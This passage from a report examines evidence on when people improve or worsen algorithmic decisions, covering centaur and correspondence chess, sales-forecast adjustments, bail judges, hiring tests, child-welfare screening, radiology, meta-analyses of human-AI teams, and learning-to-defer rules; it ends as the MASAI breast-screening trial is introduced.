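*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, from the University at Buffalo, presents a comparison of move quality by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess. He took 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments and almost as many by engines playing alone. Half of the engine performances came from international computer championships and half from a series of engine matches called CEGT. Each performance included at least 100 moves.

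Regan graded the moves with Stockfish 4, which came out in 2013, five years after the last of these tournaments. An earlier version of his study used Rybka 3, and many of the freestyle teams had used previous versions of Rybka. Switching to Stockfish 4 reduced the risk that teams would look better simply because they had followed an engine similar to the one grading them.

He ranked the performances by how often they matched Stockfish's top move, and separately by average error, meaning how much worse the chosen moves were in Stockfish's evaluation. With equal numbers in each group, about 50 of the top 100 performances should be freestyle if both groups played equally well.

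- For matching moves, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100.
- For average error, they didn't quite break even with the engines.

Both results can be true. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 70% of moves and loses 0.20 pawns on each of the others, while an engine matches on 60% and loses only 0.10 on each of the others. The team's average error is 0.06 pawns per move and the engine's is 0.04, so the team matches Stockfish more often but plays worse on average. Occasional bad overrides could produce this pattern, though Regan's figures don't show whether they did.

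Thinking time is another possible explanation. The engines' low average error came mainly from the CEGT matches, where they had considerably more time than the freestyle players did. Regan's analysis rarely took more than 20 seconds per move, less than the players spent, so he treats it as a measure of overall quality rather than of individual moves.

His comparison is the best available evidence on how well freestyle teams played, and it suggests they were competitive with engines. It can't isolate the human contribution, because the teams differed from the engines in hardware and time, and some consulted several programs. Freestyle rules also let an entrant play whatever the computer suggested.

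### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski and colleagues asked whether being good at chess helps a person who plays with an engine. They identified 112 people who had played in official centaur or engine tournaments by 2017 and collected their conventional games from 2000 onwards. Players had no engine in conventional games and could consult one at any time in centaur games. In engine games the program chose every move, but a person had selected the program, adjusted its settings and prepared its databases.

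The players' average rating was just above 1800, and their engines' was 3155. Human and engine ratings are only roughly comparable, but the people were clearly the weaker partners. The study is therefore more relevant than the 1998 match to cases where a person corrects a stronger machine.

The researchers estimated how a player's rating affected the chances of winning, drawing and losing, adjusting for the opponent's rating, colour, time limits and other factors. A rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) raised the chance of winning a conventional game by about 22 percentage points and cut the chance of losing by about 16.

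In centaur games, most of this effect disappeared. The table converts the study's coefficients into odds for a player rated 183 points higher. A value of 1 means the extra rating made no difference.

| Format | Games | Odds of winning instead of drawing | Odds of losing instead of drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4,929 | multiplied by 2.40 | multiplied by 0.48 |
| Centaur | 905 | multiplied by 1.02 | multiplied by 0.85 |

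Stronger players were no more likely to win centaur games, but they may have lost slightly fewer. Krakowski and colleagues report a 0.01% decrease in the risk of losing, which they call negligible. That figure appears to be per rating point, so a 183-point difference would lower the risk by about two percentage points. This is small compared with the 16 points in conventional chess, but not zero. In engine games, they found no reliable effect of the player's rating, though they had only 122 games.

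A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no effect, so the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit a model with the effect and one without it. It favoured the model in which neither the player's rating nor the engine's had a material effect in centaur and engine games. The engine's rating may have mattered little because the strongest programs were free or cheap, so few players had to use a much weaker one.

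A player's earlier record in the same format did predict success. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. In engine games it reduced the chance of losing by 8.4 points, though this result was no longer significant in a subset of 74 games. Skill at ordinary chess had no clear relationship with skill at centaur chess, and possibly a negative one with skill at engine chess.

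The researchers found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners in their sample. Ten had studied computing or data science and worked in those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average rating was 1994, well below master level.

This supports part of Kasparov's claim about process, since some players consistently did better than others, and not because they were better at chess. But faster computers would also give a player a consistently better record, and the factors that Krakowski and colleagues list don't include computing power. They also searched for an account of exactly how people add value in engine tournaments and couldn't find one, perhaps because players keep their settings secret.

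Strong players may also have stopped entering. The average rating in centaur events fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014. The researchers checked the tournaments from 2005 to 2008 separately and got similar results, so this change probably doesn't explain the main finding.

### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Correspondence chess has the longest record of expert players using engines. Decisive games used to be common. Hans Berliner, for example, won the 5th world championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses. When Edwards recently checked his own old games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

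The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) results tables *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* show that wins became much rarer. The table below adds the two most recent completed finals.

| World final | Years | Games won by the champion |
|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2, one through a clerical error |
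| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 1 for each of ten joint champions, because an opponent died |

No game in the 33rd final was won through play. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins, all ten caused by the sudden death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. The ten players who received those wins had drawn all their other games, so they shared the title.

The 34th final is heading the same way. In August 2026, Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* listed 54% of the games as finished, or about 57 of the 105 games among 15 players, "unfortunately all in draws". The rest could still include some wins, since a player with winning chances has more reason to play on than one in a completely even position.

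Even some losses in earlier finals may have had little to do with chess. In the forum discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one commenter noticed that only the last-placed player had won or lost more than two games. They checked a couple of that player's losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were equal.

In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) nevertheless attributes his success partly to his own contribution, not only to the best computers. He says his new opening ideas and long manoeuvres were human in origin and checked by computer, and argues that engines still have trouble with long-term planning when the pawns are locked.

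His game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final shows what he means. Edwards had a four-step plan to make Black advance a particular pawn, after which he expected to bring his rooks across the board and win. By his count, it took 37 moves to get the pawn to the square he wanted at that stage. He thought he could force it forward again, but this would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, after which the rules allow a draw. He tried another route, and the game ended in a draw.

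Nobody knows whether his plan would have won without the 50-move rule. The plan also took dozens of moves, so a human who intervenes only occasionally couldn't give that kind of help.

### Do people now add nothing?

Human players may still be contributing despite the draws. A draw is probably the correct result when both sides play well enough. Once engines reach that level, a person can't improve much on it, and a useful idea may leave the result unchanged. A human move that saves a position the engine would have lost also appears in the table as a draw.

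Both sides in a correspondence game also have human help. If the humans contribute equally, the score stays level whether they contribute a lot or nothing.

The finals have no engine-only entry, such as the novice-run engine suggested earlier. Suppose such an entry would lose 2% of its games against the finalists, and a good human would prevent all those losses. The engine alone would still have about a 72% chance of finishing a 16-game final unbeaten, and it would need about 150 games for a 95% chance of losing at least once. A single final would therefore be too small to detect a human contribution of this size, even with an engine-only entry as a control.

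All 126 games in the 33rd final were drawn. If the games are treated as independent, this implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2.4% of such games would have a winner. Any difference in skill between these teams therefore had very little effect on their results against one another. The draws also suggest that the players rarely overrode their engines with losing moves, perhaps because they checked their ideas with an engine first.

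Starting from more difficult positions would better test whether a human helps the engine. Teams with and without a human could take turns defending a serious but defensible disadvantage against the same opponent. There would be more losses to prevent, so fewer games would be needed to find out whether the human prevents any.

In a 2017 freestyle chess tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine called Zor finished first and the best centaur finished third. This is a poor result for the centaurs, but it comes from a single event with unequal hardware. Neither this result nor the amateurs' victory in 2005 settles whether centaurs play better than engines alone.

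People may still add something to top engines in ordinary games, but there is little evidence that they do, and any contribution is probably small. This fits the earlier error-rate calculation, in which overrides by an equally skilled person became harmful as the system made fewer mistakes.

### From choosing moves to choosing tools

Cowen divides this history into stages. As Behavioral Scientist summarises them, the machine at first adds little to what the person can do. Later it benefits from human help, then it needs only a tiny bit of guidance now and then, and eventually people should leave it alone.

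Occasional overrides belong to the stage when the machine needs only a little guidance, which in chess may have been short. Humans and engines were still fairly evenly matched in 2003, and by 2017 Collins thought the gap between the best freestyle teams and the best software was closing or already closed. These dates are rough because nobody ran the same comparison every year. Knowing the stages also isn't enough to decide when to stop intervening, which would require the error rates or override results of a particular person and machine.

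Cowen wrote in a 2024 post that engines became so strong that it no longer made sense for a person to choose between them. Choosing became useful again when engines that worked on quite different principles appeared, but this time a program made the choice. In *Diversifying AI*, whose challenge positions appeared in the previous section, researchers combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, each trained for a different strategy. The combined system played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles designed to confuse engines.

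A team can therefore still benefit from having several kinds of player after human judgment has stopped being useful for choosing between them. Similarly, in the simulated teams described earlier, the practical managers gained nothing from the weaker player once the other was much stronger. A person might still know something about the engines' weaknesses that the selecting program has missed, but would now have to improve on that program as well as on the engines.

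Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that the human role shifts rather than simply disappearing. They describe a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between jobs with positive synergy and those without it. As engines improve, human involvement in choosing individual moves may no longer produce positive synergy, while selecting and organising the engines remains useful.

The argument fits the winners with computing backgrounds in Krakowski and colleagues' study, its main evidence from competitive chess. But the study's data end in 2017. Stockfish added a neural network in 2020, and correspondence finals since then have had almost no wins, so they offer little evidence about which skills help players win. Ciancarini and Pareschi's own survey found that only seven of 84 recent groups of chess studies measured whether humans and AI complement each other, so there is little other recent evidence for or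 against the argument.

Moving to a higher-level job may also protect the human's role only temporarily. Deciding which engine to trust was such a job, and a program has taken it over. Programs could also take over tuning an engine's settings. Researchers could test this by giving an expert and an automatic tuning program the same engine, hardware and preparation time, then having both tuned versions play a third copy with default settings. If the expert's version did no better than the program's, the expert would have added nothing that software couldn't supply.

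## Human overrides of algorithms in forecasting, courts, hiring and medicine

Outside games, counting overrides is often easier than working out what would have happened without them. In chess, a researcher can go back to a position and try the move that nobody played, but when a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial.

### Judging the decision not taken

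Researchers call this a *selection problem*, because people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants, a judge releases 50 of them anyway, and ten of those 50 miss their court date. The 50 who stayed in jail might have missed court at a different rate than 20%. Their rate would be higher if the judge released the safer half, and lower if the judge misread people and detained the safer half. The court's records would look the same in both cases.

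Overrides in the cautious direction are especially hard to evaluate. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released, so the data can't show whether the detention was necessary. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject, and child-protection agencies with calls they don't investigate.

### Sales forecasts

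Sales forecasting mostly avoids this problem, because both the software's forecast and the person's can be compared with actual sales. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives an example in which software predicts sales of 600 units, a planner raises the forecast to 650, and the company sells 580. The override increases the error from 20 units to 70.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) covers 66,068 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. Planners at the manufacturers changed 61%, 63% and 92% of the software's forecasts. At the retailer they changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. Fildes and Goodwin's article gives an average of 75%, but the share across all the forecasts was 19%, because most of them came from the retailer.

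The table shows the average percentage error of the forecasts that planners changed.

| Adjustment | Number | Error before | Error after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 21% |

Downward adjustments to forecasts helped a lot, while upward ones did harm. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. The journal version of the study (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports the same difference.

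The manufacturers' upward adjustments also show why override precision isn't enough to judge overrides. Judging from the study's figures, about half or slightly more of these adjustments reduced the error. But an adjustment in the wrong direction added 44 percentage points to the error on average, while one in the right direction but too small removed only 16. With losses so much larger than gains, the planner must be right far more than half the time under the break-even rule.

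Larger adjustments were more reliable. When the manufacturers' planners made a relatively large upward change, they had the direction right 74% of the time, compared with 55% for small ones. For downward changes the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that a big change takes courage, so planners make one only when they have a good reason, such as a known event that the software can't take into account. People seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts near the start of the agenda, before they get tired.

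Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the manufacturers' adjustments cut the average error by 3.6 points, and say that a ban on upward adjustments would have increased this reduction to over 20 points. The two figures don't seem comparable, because 3.6 matches the average over adjustments in both directions, while 20 matches the average over downward adjustments alone. Across the same 7,405 forecasts, cancelling the upward adjustments would have cut the error by about 9.3 points, which is still more than twice the reduction the planners achieved.

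The retailer's planners intervened least often, and their upward changes were very poor forecasts of sales. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which should be higher than expected sales. Before deciding that a person's overrides are bad, a researcher needs to check that the person and the algorithm are estimating the same quantity.

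The retailer's software was also less accurate than simply repeating the previous week's sales would have been. Improving on its forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a person could improve on those of a strong system.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) supports the basic pattern with more data, reanalysing about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to do harm. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. The adjusted forecasts became more accurate when corrected for the planners' usual bias.

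*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) covers more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners were good at choosing whether to raise or lower a forecast and how far to lower it, but bad at choosing how far to raise it. The researchers used this to design a method that needs very little input from planners and is about as accurate as more traditional methods. In an online experiment, it cut planning time by 38%. So a person may know that a forecast is too low but not by how much, and an intervention can use their judgment of the direction alone.

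### Judges and bail

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss court or face a new arrest before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason.

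The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Because the algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, more than half of the overrides were detentions, which have no observable outcome.

The researchers filled this gap using the court's rotating shifts, which assign cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants. Their method works like this:

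- Take all the defendants below some risk score. A judge who releases 95% of them reveals almost the whole group's misconduct rate, because only 5% of the outcomes are missing.
- Plot every judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. Fit a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the group's misconduct rate if everyone in it went free.
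- Repeat this for many risk scores, to find what misconduct rate the algorithm would produce at any given release rate.
- Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge isn't marked down for being lenient.

At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges (standard error 6 points) did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), also reports the 90% figure.

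This result depends on random assignment. When the researchers ignored it and allowed for every possible outcome among the detained defendants, they could only say that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. Experience and political affiliation didn't predict which judges were better, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. The better judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

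Weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, without detectably reducing misconduct.

This ability appears to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose earlier cases predicted that they would do one point worse than the algorithm did 0.69 points worse on average in the later half. Past results could therefore help a court decide who should have the power to override, though the estimates are too noisy to grade individual judges reliably.

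Judges may care about something other than the algorithm's target. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might worry more about violent crime than missed hearings. When each type of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges still underperformed the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release, so a trade-off between accuracy and racial fairness is unlikely to explain the result.

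Override rates can also reflect the consequences judges face, not just their disagreement with the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, judges made lenient decisions 30–40% more often when the algorithm recommended leniency. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, find it easier to release someone if part of the blame for a bad outcome would fall on the algorithm.

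### Managers and hiring tests

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018, first circulated in 2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The data covered 300,000 hires, according to ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*. An early summary of the paper says the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and that testing made new workers stay in the job about 15% longer.

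Managers could still hire against the test's recommendations. Nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, so the researchers compared managers who faced similar pools of applicants. Managers who overruled the test more often ended up with worse workers on average. Their workers should have been better if they had overruled the test because they noticed something useful.

This result compares managers and doesn't assess individual overrides. A manager who overrides often might still make a few excellent exceptions, and a bad manager might both ignore tests and drive workers away. The bail study found no clear link between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did, so an override rate alone is a poor guide to a person's skill in a new setting.

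### Screeners with a faulty risk score

A software fault let researchers see whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong. In Allegheny County, child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also labelled the highest-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations, which workers could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Some scores were wrong because the system read certain facts about a family as zero.

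De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 referrals and recalculated what the scores should have been. Workers declined to investigate 34% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory. Of the cases it labelled mandatory by mistake, they declined 43% and sent the other 57% for investigation.

The workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. These seem to have been good choices, since more than half of the investigated cases with a score that was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

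De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could hear the call and look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. This comes close to the broken-leg case, because the workers had specific facts that the faulty score left out. But they may not have noticed any error, since someone who mostly ignored the score and read the file would also make decisions that matched the corrected score.

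The recalculated score is an imperfect standard too, since it shows what the tool would have predicted with the right inputs, and that prediction may still be wrong about a particular child. The evidence from family visits has a selection problem, because nobody visited the families whose cases workers turned down. Even so, the study is good evidence that people can protect against a system's faults if they have their own access to the facts. It is weaker evidence on whether they could improve on the tool when it works properly.

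### Radiologists with AI predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023; last revised November 2025) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI didn't have. This design removes much of the selection problem, because the researchers can observe readings with and without each kind of help.

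The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they already knew. As in the earlier X-ray example, when a doctor and an AI rely on some of the same information, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

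The study measures how radiologists combine information, which isn't quite the same as how often they override a default. The knee-scan experiment near the start of this report measured overrides directly and found that 46% were correct, slightly worse than a coin flip between the two diagnoses.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either a person or the AI alone than to a person with AI help. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher who co-wrote the study, and the physician Eric Topol also argue for separate roles in an editorial summarised by RSNA (2025).

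Pooling human and AI opinions can work better than having one person decide when to overrule the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because humans and AI tended to make different errors. Doctors can therefore contribute useful information even when their overrides don't help.

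The same question arises when doctors depart from medical guidelines, even with no AI involved. Angelova and colleagues cite research on patients with an irregular heartbeat, which found that measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures from the guidelines. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more. Departing from a guideline may reflect expertise in some settings and error in others.

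### What the meta-analyses add

These field studies cover only a few jobs. The broadest summary of experiments is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which lets researchers compare tasks scored in different ways.

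People with AI did better than people alone, with *g* = 0.64. But average synergy was negative, at *g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The average hides a large difference:

| Better partner when working alone | Average synergy (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

The human-AI teams tended to beat both partners when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results varied widely between experiments. Average synergy was −0.27 for tasks that required choosing between fixed options and +0.19 for tasks that involved creating something, though the second figure wasn't statistically different from zero.

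The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers only generative AI, again found negative average synergy, at −0.35 across 171 results from 54 experiments and −0.20 after they removed eight experiments with unusual results. Earlier results had given some reason to think that newer systems might do better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the original meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

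For this update, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update also leaves out preprints, so it may miss some of the newest systems. Still, almost none of its studies were in the earlier meta-analysis, so it is close to an independent replication.

The positive synergy Riedl and Weidmann found with GPT-4o is an exception. In their study, people using AI did better than they had alone, even on questions the AI couldn't solve by itself. Copying the AI's answers can't easily explain this improvement, and the researchers point to skills such as asking good questions and checking for errors.

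Neither meta-analysis directly measures occasional intervention. Nearly all the systems in the 2024 analysis gave people advice and left every final decision to them. Someone allowed only a few overrides can do less damage and might save them for the clearest errors. The figure of −0.54 is a good reason to doubt that a weaker person can correct a stronger system, but it isn't an estimate of how much a few overrides would help or hurt.

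Dividing the work may be more promising. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but with so few experiments the true value could easily be negative. The 2026 update also found better synergy when people and AI divided the work, but that comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways.

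### Distrust and poor discrimination

One of the two main explanations for why people override algorithms badly is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a person would. In an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, described in Behavioral Scientist, people predicted how well MBA students would do. While practising, they saw that an algorithm's answers were generally far better than their own. They could then use the algorithm for predictions that earned money, but most didn't, and they earned less as a result. The researchers suggested that people focused much more on the algorithm's apparently stupid mistakes than on their own more frequent ones.

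Other experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review suggest that people rely on an algorithm less after it repeats the same mistake. Giving them some control over its output can counter this, and people will knowingly accept lower accuracy to have that control. Allowing people a small, fixed number of overrides might therefore make them more willing to accept the algorithm's other decisions, though these experiments didn't test such a limit.

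The other explanation is *poor discrimination*, meaning that people can't tell when the algorithm is wrong and when it is right. Vaccaro and colleagues propose this as a reason why teams do badly when the AI is the better partner. Their main example is the earlier experiment in which synergy was negative for fake hotel reviews, where the AI outperformed people, and positive for bird photographs, where people outperformed the AI. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment didn't vary people's ability to tell when the AI was wrong separately from their skill at the task.

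The two explanations call for different remedies. If an algorithm gets ten of 100 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a person overrides 20 decisions without being able to tell which are wrong, the person will on average fix two errors and introduce 18 new ones. Persuading the person to trust the algorithm more might cut the overrides to ten, which would on average fix one error and introduce nine. That would halve the damage, but still only 10% of the overrides would correct an error. Raising that share requires better information or better judgment about which decisions to change.

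The field evidence suggests that poor overrides happen more because people misjudge when the algorithm is wrong than because they distrust it. In the bail court, the better and weaker judges had similar override rates, but if distrust were the main problem, the judges who overrode most often should have done worst. In forecasting, planners' downward changes helped and their upward ones did harm, which general distrust of the software can't explain. Distrust may still matter in radiology, where doctors gave the AI too little weight. The hiring result fits either explanation, since managers who overruled the test more often may have trusted it less or judged applicants worse.

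## Systems that decide when to consult a person

People often misjudge when an algorithm is wrong, so it may be better to let the system choose which cases a person sees. The person then doesn't have to follow every decision to spot the bad ones. But the system has to detect when it is likely to be wrong and roughly estimate whether the person would do better.

### Chow's rule

The standard starting point is *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who worked out in the 1950s when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to answer. Chow assigned a fixed penalty to declining. If a person answers instead, that person can also make mistakes, so the system should hand over a case when the expected penalty for its own error is greater than the penalty for consulting plus the expected penalty for the person's error. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives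 a modern version of the rule for trained classifiers.

Suppose that an error costs 1, whoever makes it, and a consultation costs 0.05. If the system is right with probability *q* and the person is wrong with probability *w*, the system should consult when

1 − *q* > 0.05 + *w*.

A person who never errs has *w* = 0, so the system should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If the person errs 4% of the time, this threshold drops to 91%, and if the person errs 20% of the time, it drops to 75%. Higher stakes raise the threshold. If an error costs 10 and a consultation still costs 0.05, the threshold for a person who never errs is 99.5%.

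### When the system's confidence is wrong

These thresholds only work if the system is *well calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

For example, consulting the person who errs 4% of the time incurs an average loss of 0.09. For a weaker system, 600 of 1,000 cases are easy and 400 are hard, and it gets 98% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones right. A stronger system has the same accuracy on easy and hard cases, but 900 are easy for it and 100 are hard.

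| System | Consultations | Total cost | Total cost if it never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, well calibrated | 400 | 48 | 132 |
| Stronger, well calibrated | 100 | 27 | 48 |
| Stronger, but 95% sure on hard cases | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Stronger, but only 90% sure on easy cases | 1,000 | 90 | 48 |

When both systems are well calibrated, the stronger one asks a quarter as often, and the total benefit of asking falls from 84 to 21. The overconfident version never asks, because 95% is above the threshold. It does only as well as the weaker system does with a person's help, so its overconfidence cancels out the whole improvement. The underconfident version does even worse, because it consults a person on 900 cases it would have handled better alone.

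A system that decides when to consult a person needs to be less confident on hard cases, as well as well calibrated. The stronger system is right on 95.2% of cases. If it reported 95.2% confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated but would never consult a person.

In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of 50 works, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) report that deployed language models rarely express doubt unless asked, and that the confidence they then state is usually much too high. Experiments with people have linked these overconfident statements to excessive reliance on the models and more errors.

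The review also describes a partial remedy called *conformal prediction*. The system lists every option it considers plausible, and its developers use past cases to decide how long the list must be to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. A robot can then ask for help whenever its list has more than one option. The 95% is an average over cases that resemble the past ones, so it may not hold when the robot moves to a new building.

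### Learning to defer

The thresholds above use a single error rate for the person, but a person may be excellent on some cases and poor on others. Suppose a system is right on 80% of blurred scans and 80% of scans showing unusual anatomy, while a doctor is right on 60% of the blurred scans and 98% of the unusual ones. With 100 scans of each kind, and each consultation counted as 0.05 of an error, never asking the doctor gives a total of 40. Always asking gives 52, because the doctor makes 42 errors and the consultations add 10. Asking only about unusual anatomy gives 27, but a confidence threshold can't separate those scans from the blurred ones because the system's confidence is 80% on both.

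*Learning to defer* means training the hand-over rule on both the system's errors and the person's. For each case *x*, let S(*x*) be 1 if the system is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let H(*x*) be the same for the person. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it. Training tries to minimise the average of

(1 − *r*(*x*))·S(*x*) + *r*(*x*)·(H(*x*) + *c*).

The total loss is the system's errors on the cases it keeps, plus the person's errors on the cases handed over, plus a penalty *c* for each consultation. To minimize this loss, the system hands over a case when the person's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than *c*.

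*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives this objective without the consultation cost, and notes that the expert may know something the classifier doesn't. This is the broken-leg argument again. The system can't detect the broken leg, but it can use past cases to learn when the person tends to have such facts.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, made this practical for classifiers with many possible answers. The objective is hard to train on because each answer is scored as simply right or wrong, so a small improvement to the model may not change the score. They replaced it with a smoother substitute and proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the substitute leads to the best rule for the original objective. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024)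 describes a common set-up that adds "hand over" to the list of possible answers. Choosing it adds a fixed penalty, plus a further penalty if the expert is wrong.

Developers can train a system together with its rule for handing cases to a person, or add the rule to a finished system. Training them together lets a small system specialize in the cases it will keep. But it may then be especially weak on the cases it hands over, which matters if nobody is available to answer.

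Either way, the developers need a fairly large sample of cases with both the correct answers and the person's answers. If a doctor gets four of 100 test cases wrong, the doctor's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%, which would put the threshold in the first example anywhere from 94% down to 85%. Learning the doctor's error rate separately for each kind of case takes many more answers. And if the system is much stronger than the person, the sample will contain few cases where the person is right and the system is wrong, which was a difficulty for the trained manager in the chess teams.

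The rule can also go out of date. If a new doctor is right on only 75% of scans with unusual anatomy, a rule trained on the old doctor's answers will keep handing those scans over, even though the system alone would make fewer errors. A new scanner could change the accuracy of both the doctor and the system. The developers may not notice, because once the rule is running they see the person's answers only on the cases it hands over. This is the same selection problem as in bail and hiring. They could avoid it by sending the person a small random sample of the other cases, though this would require some extra consultations.

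Recent research tries to relax these requirements. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* deals with experts who change over time, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a changing set of experts. Work cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers training when some of the experts' answers are missing and controlling each expert's workload.

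### Breast screening in the MASAI trial

The best-tested example in everyday use is breast screening, although it uses a simple risk score rather than a trained hand-over rule. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms need a second reading.

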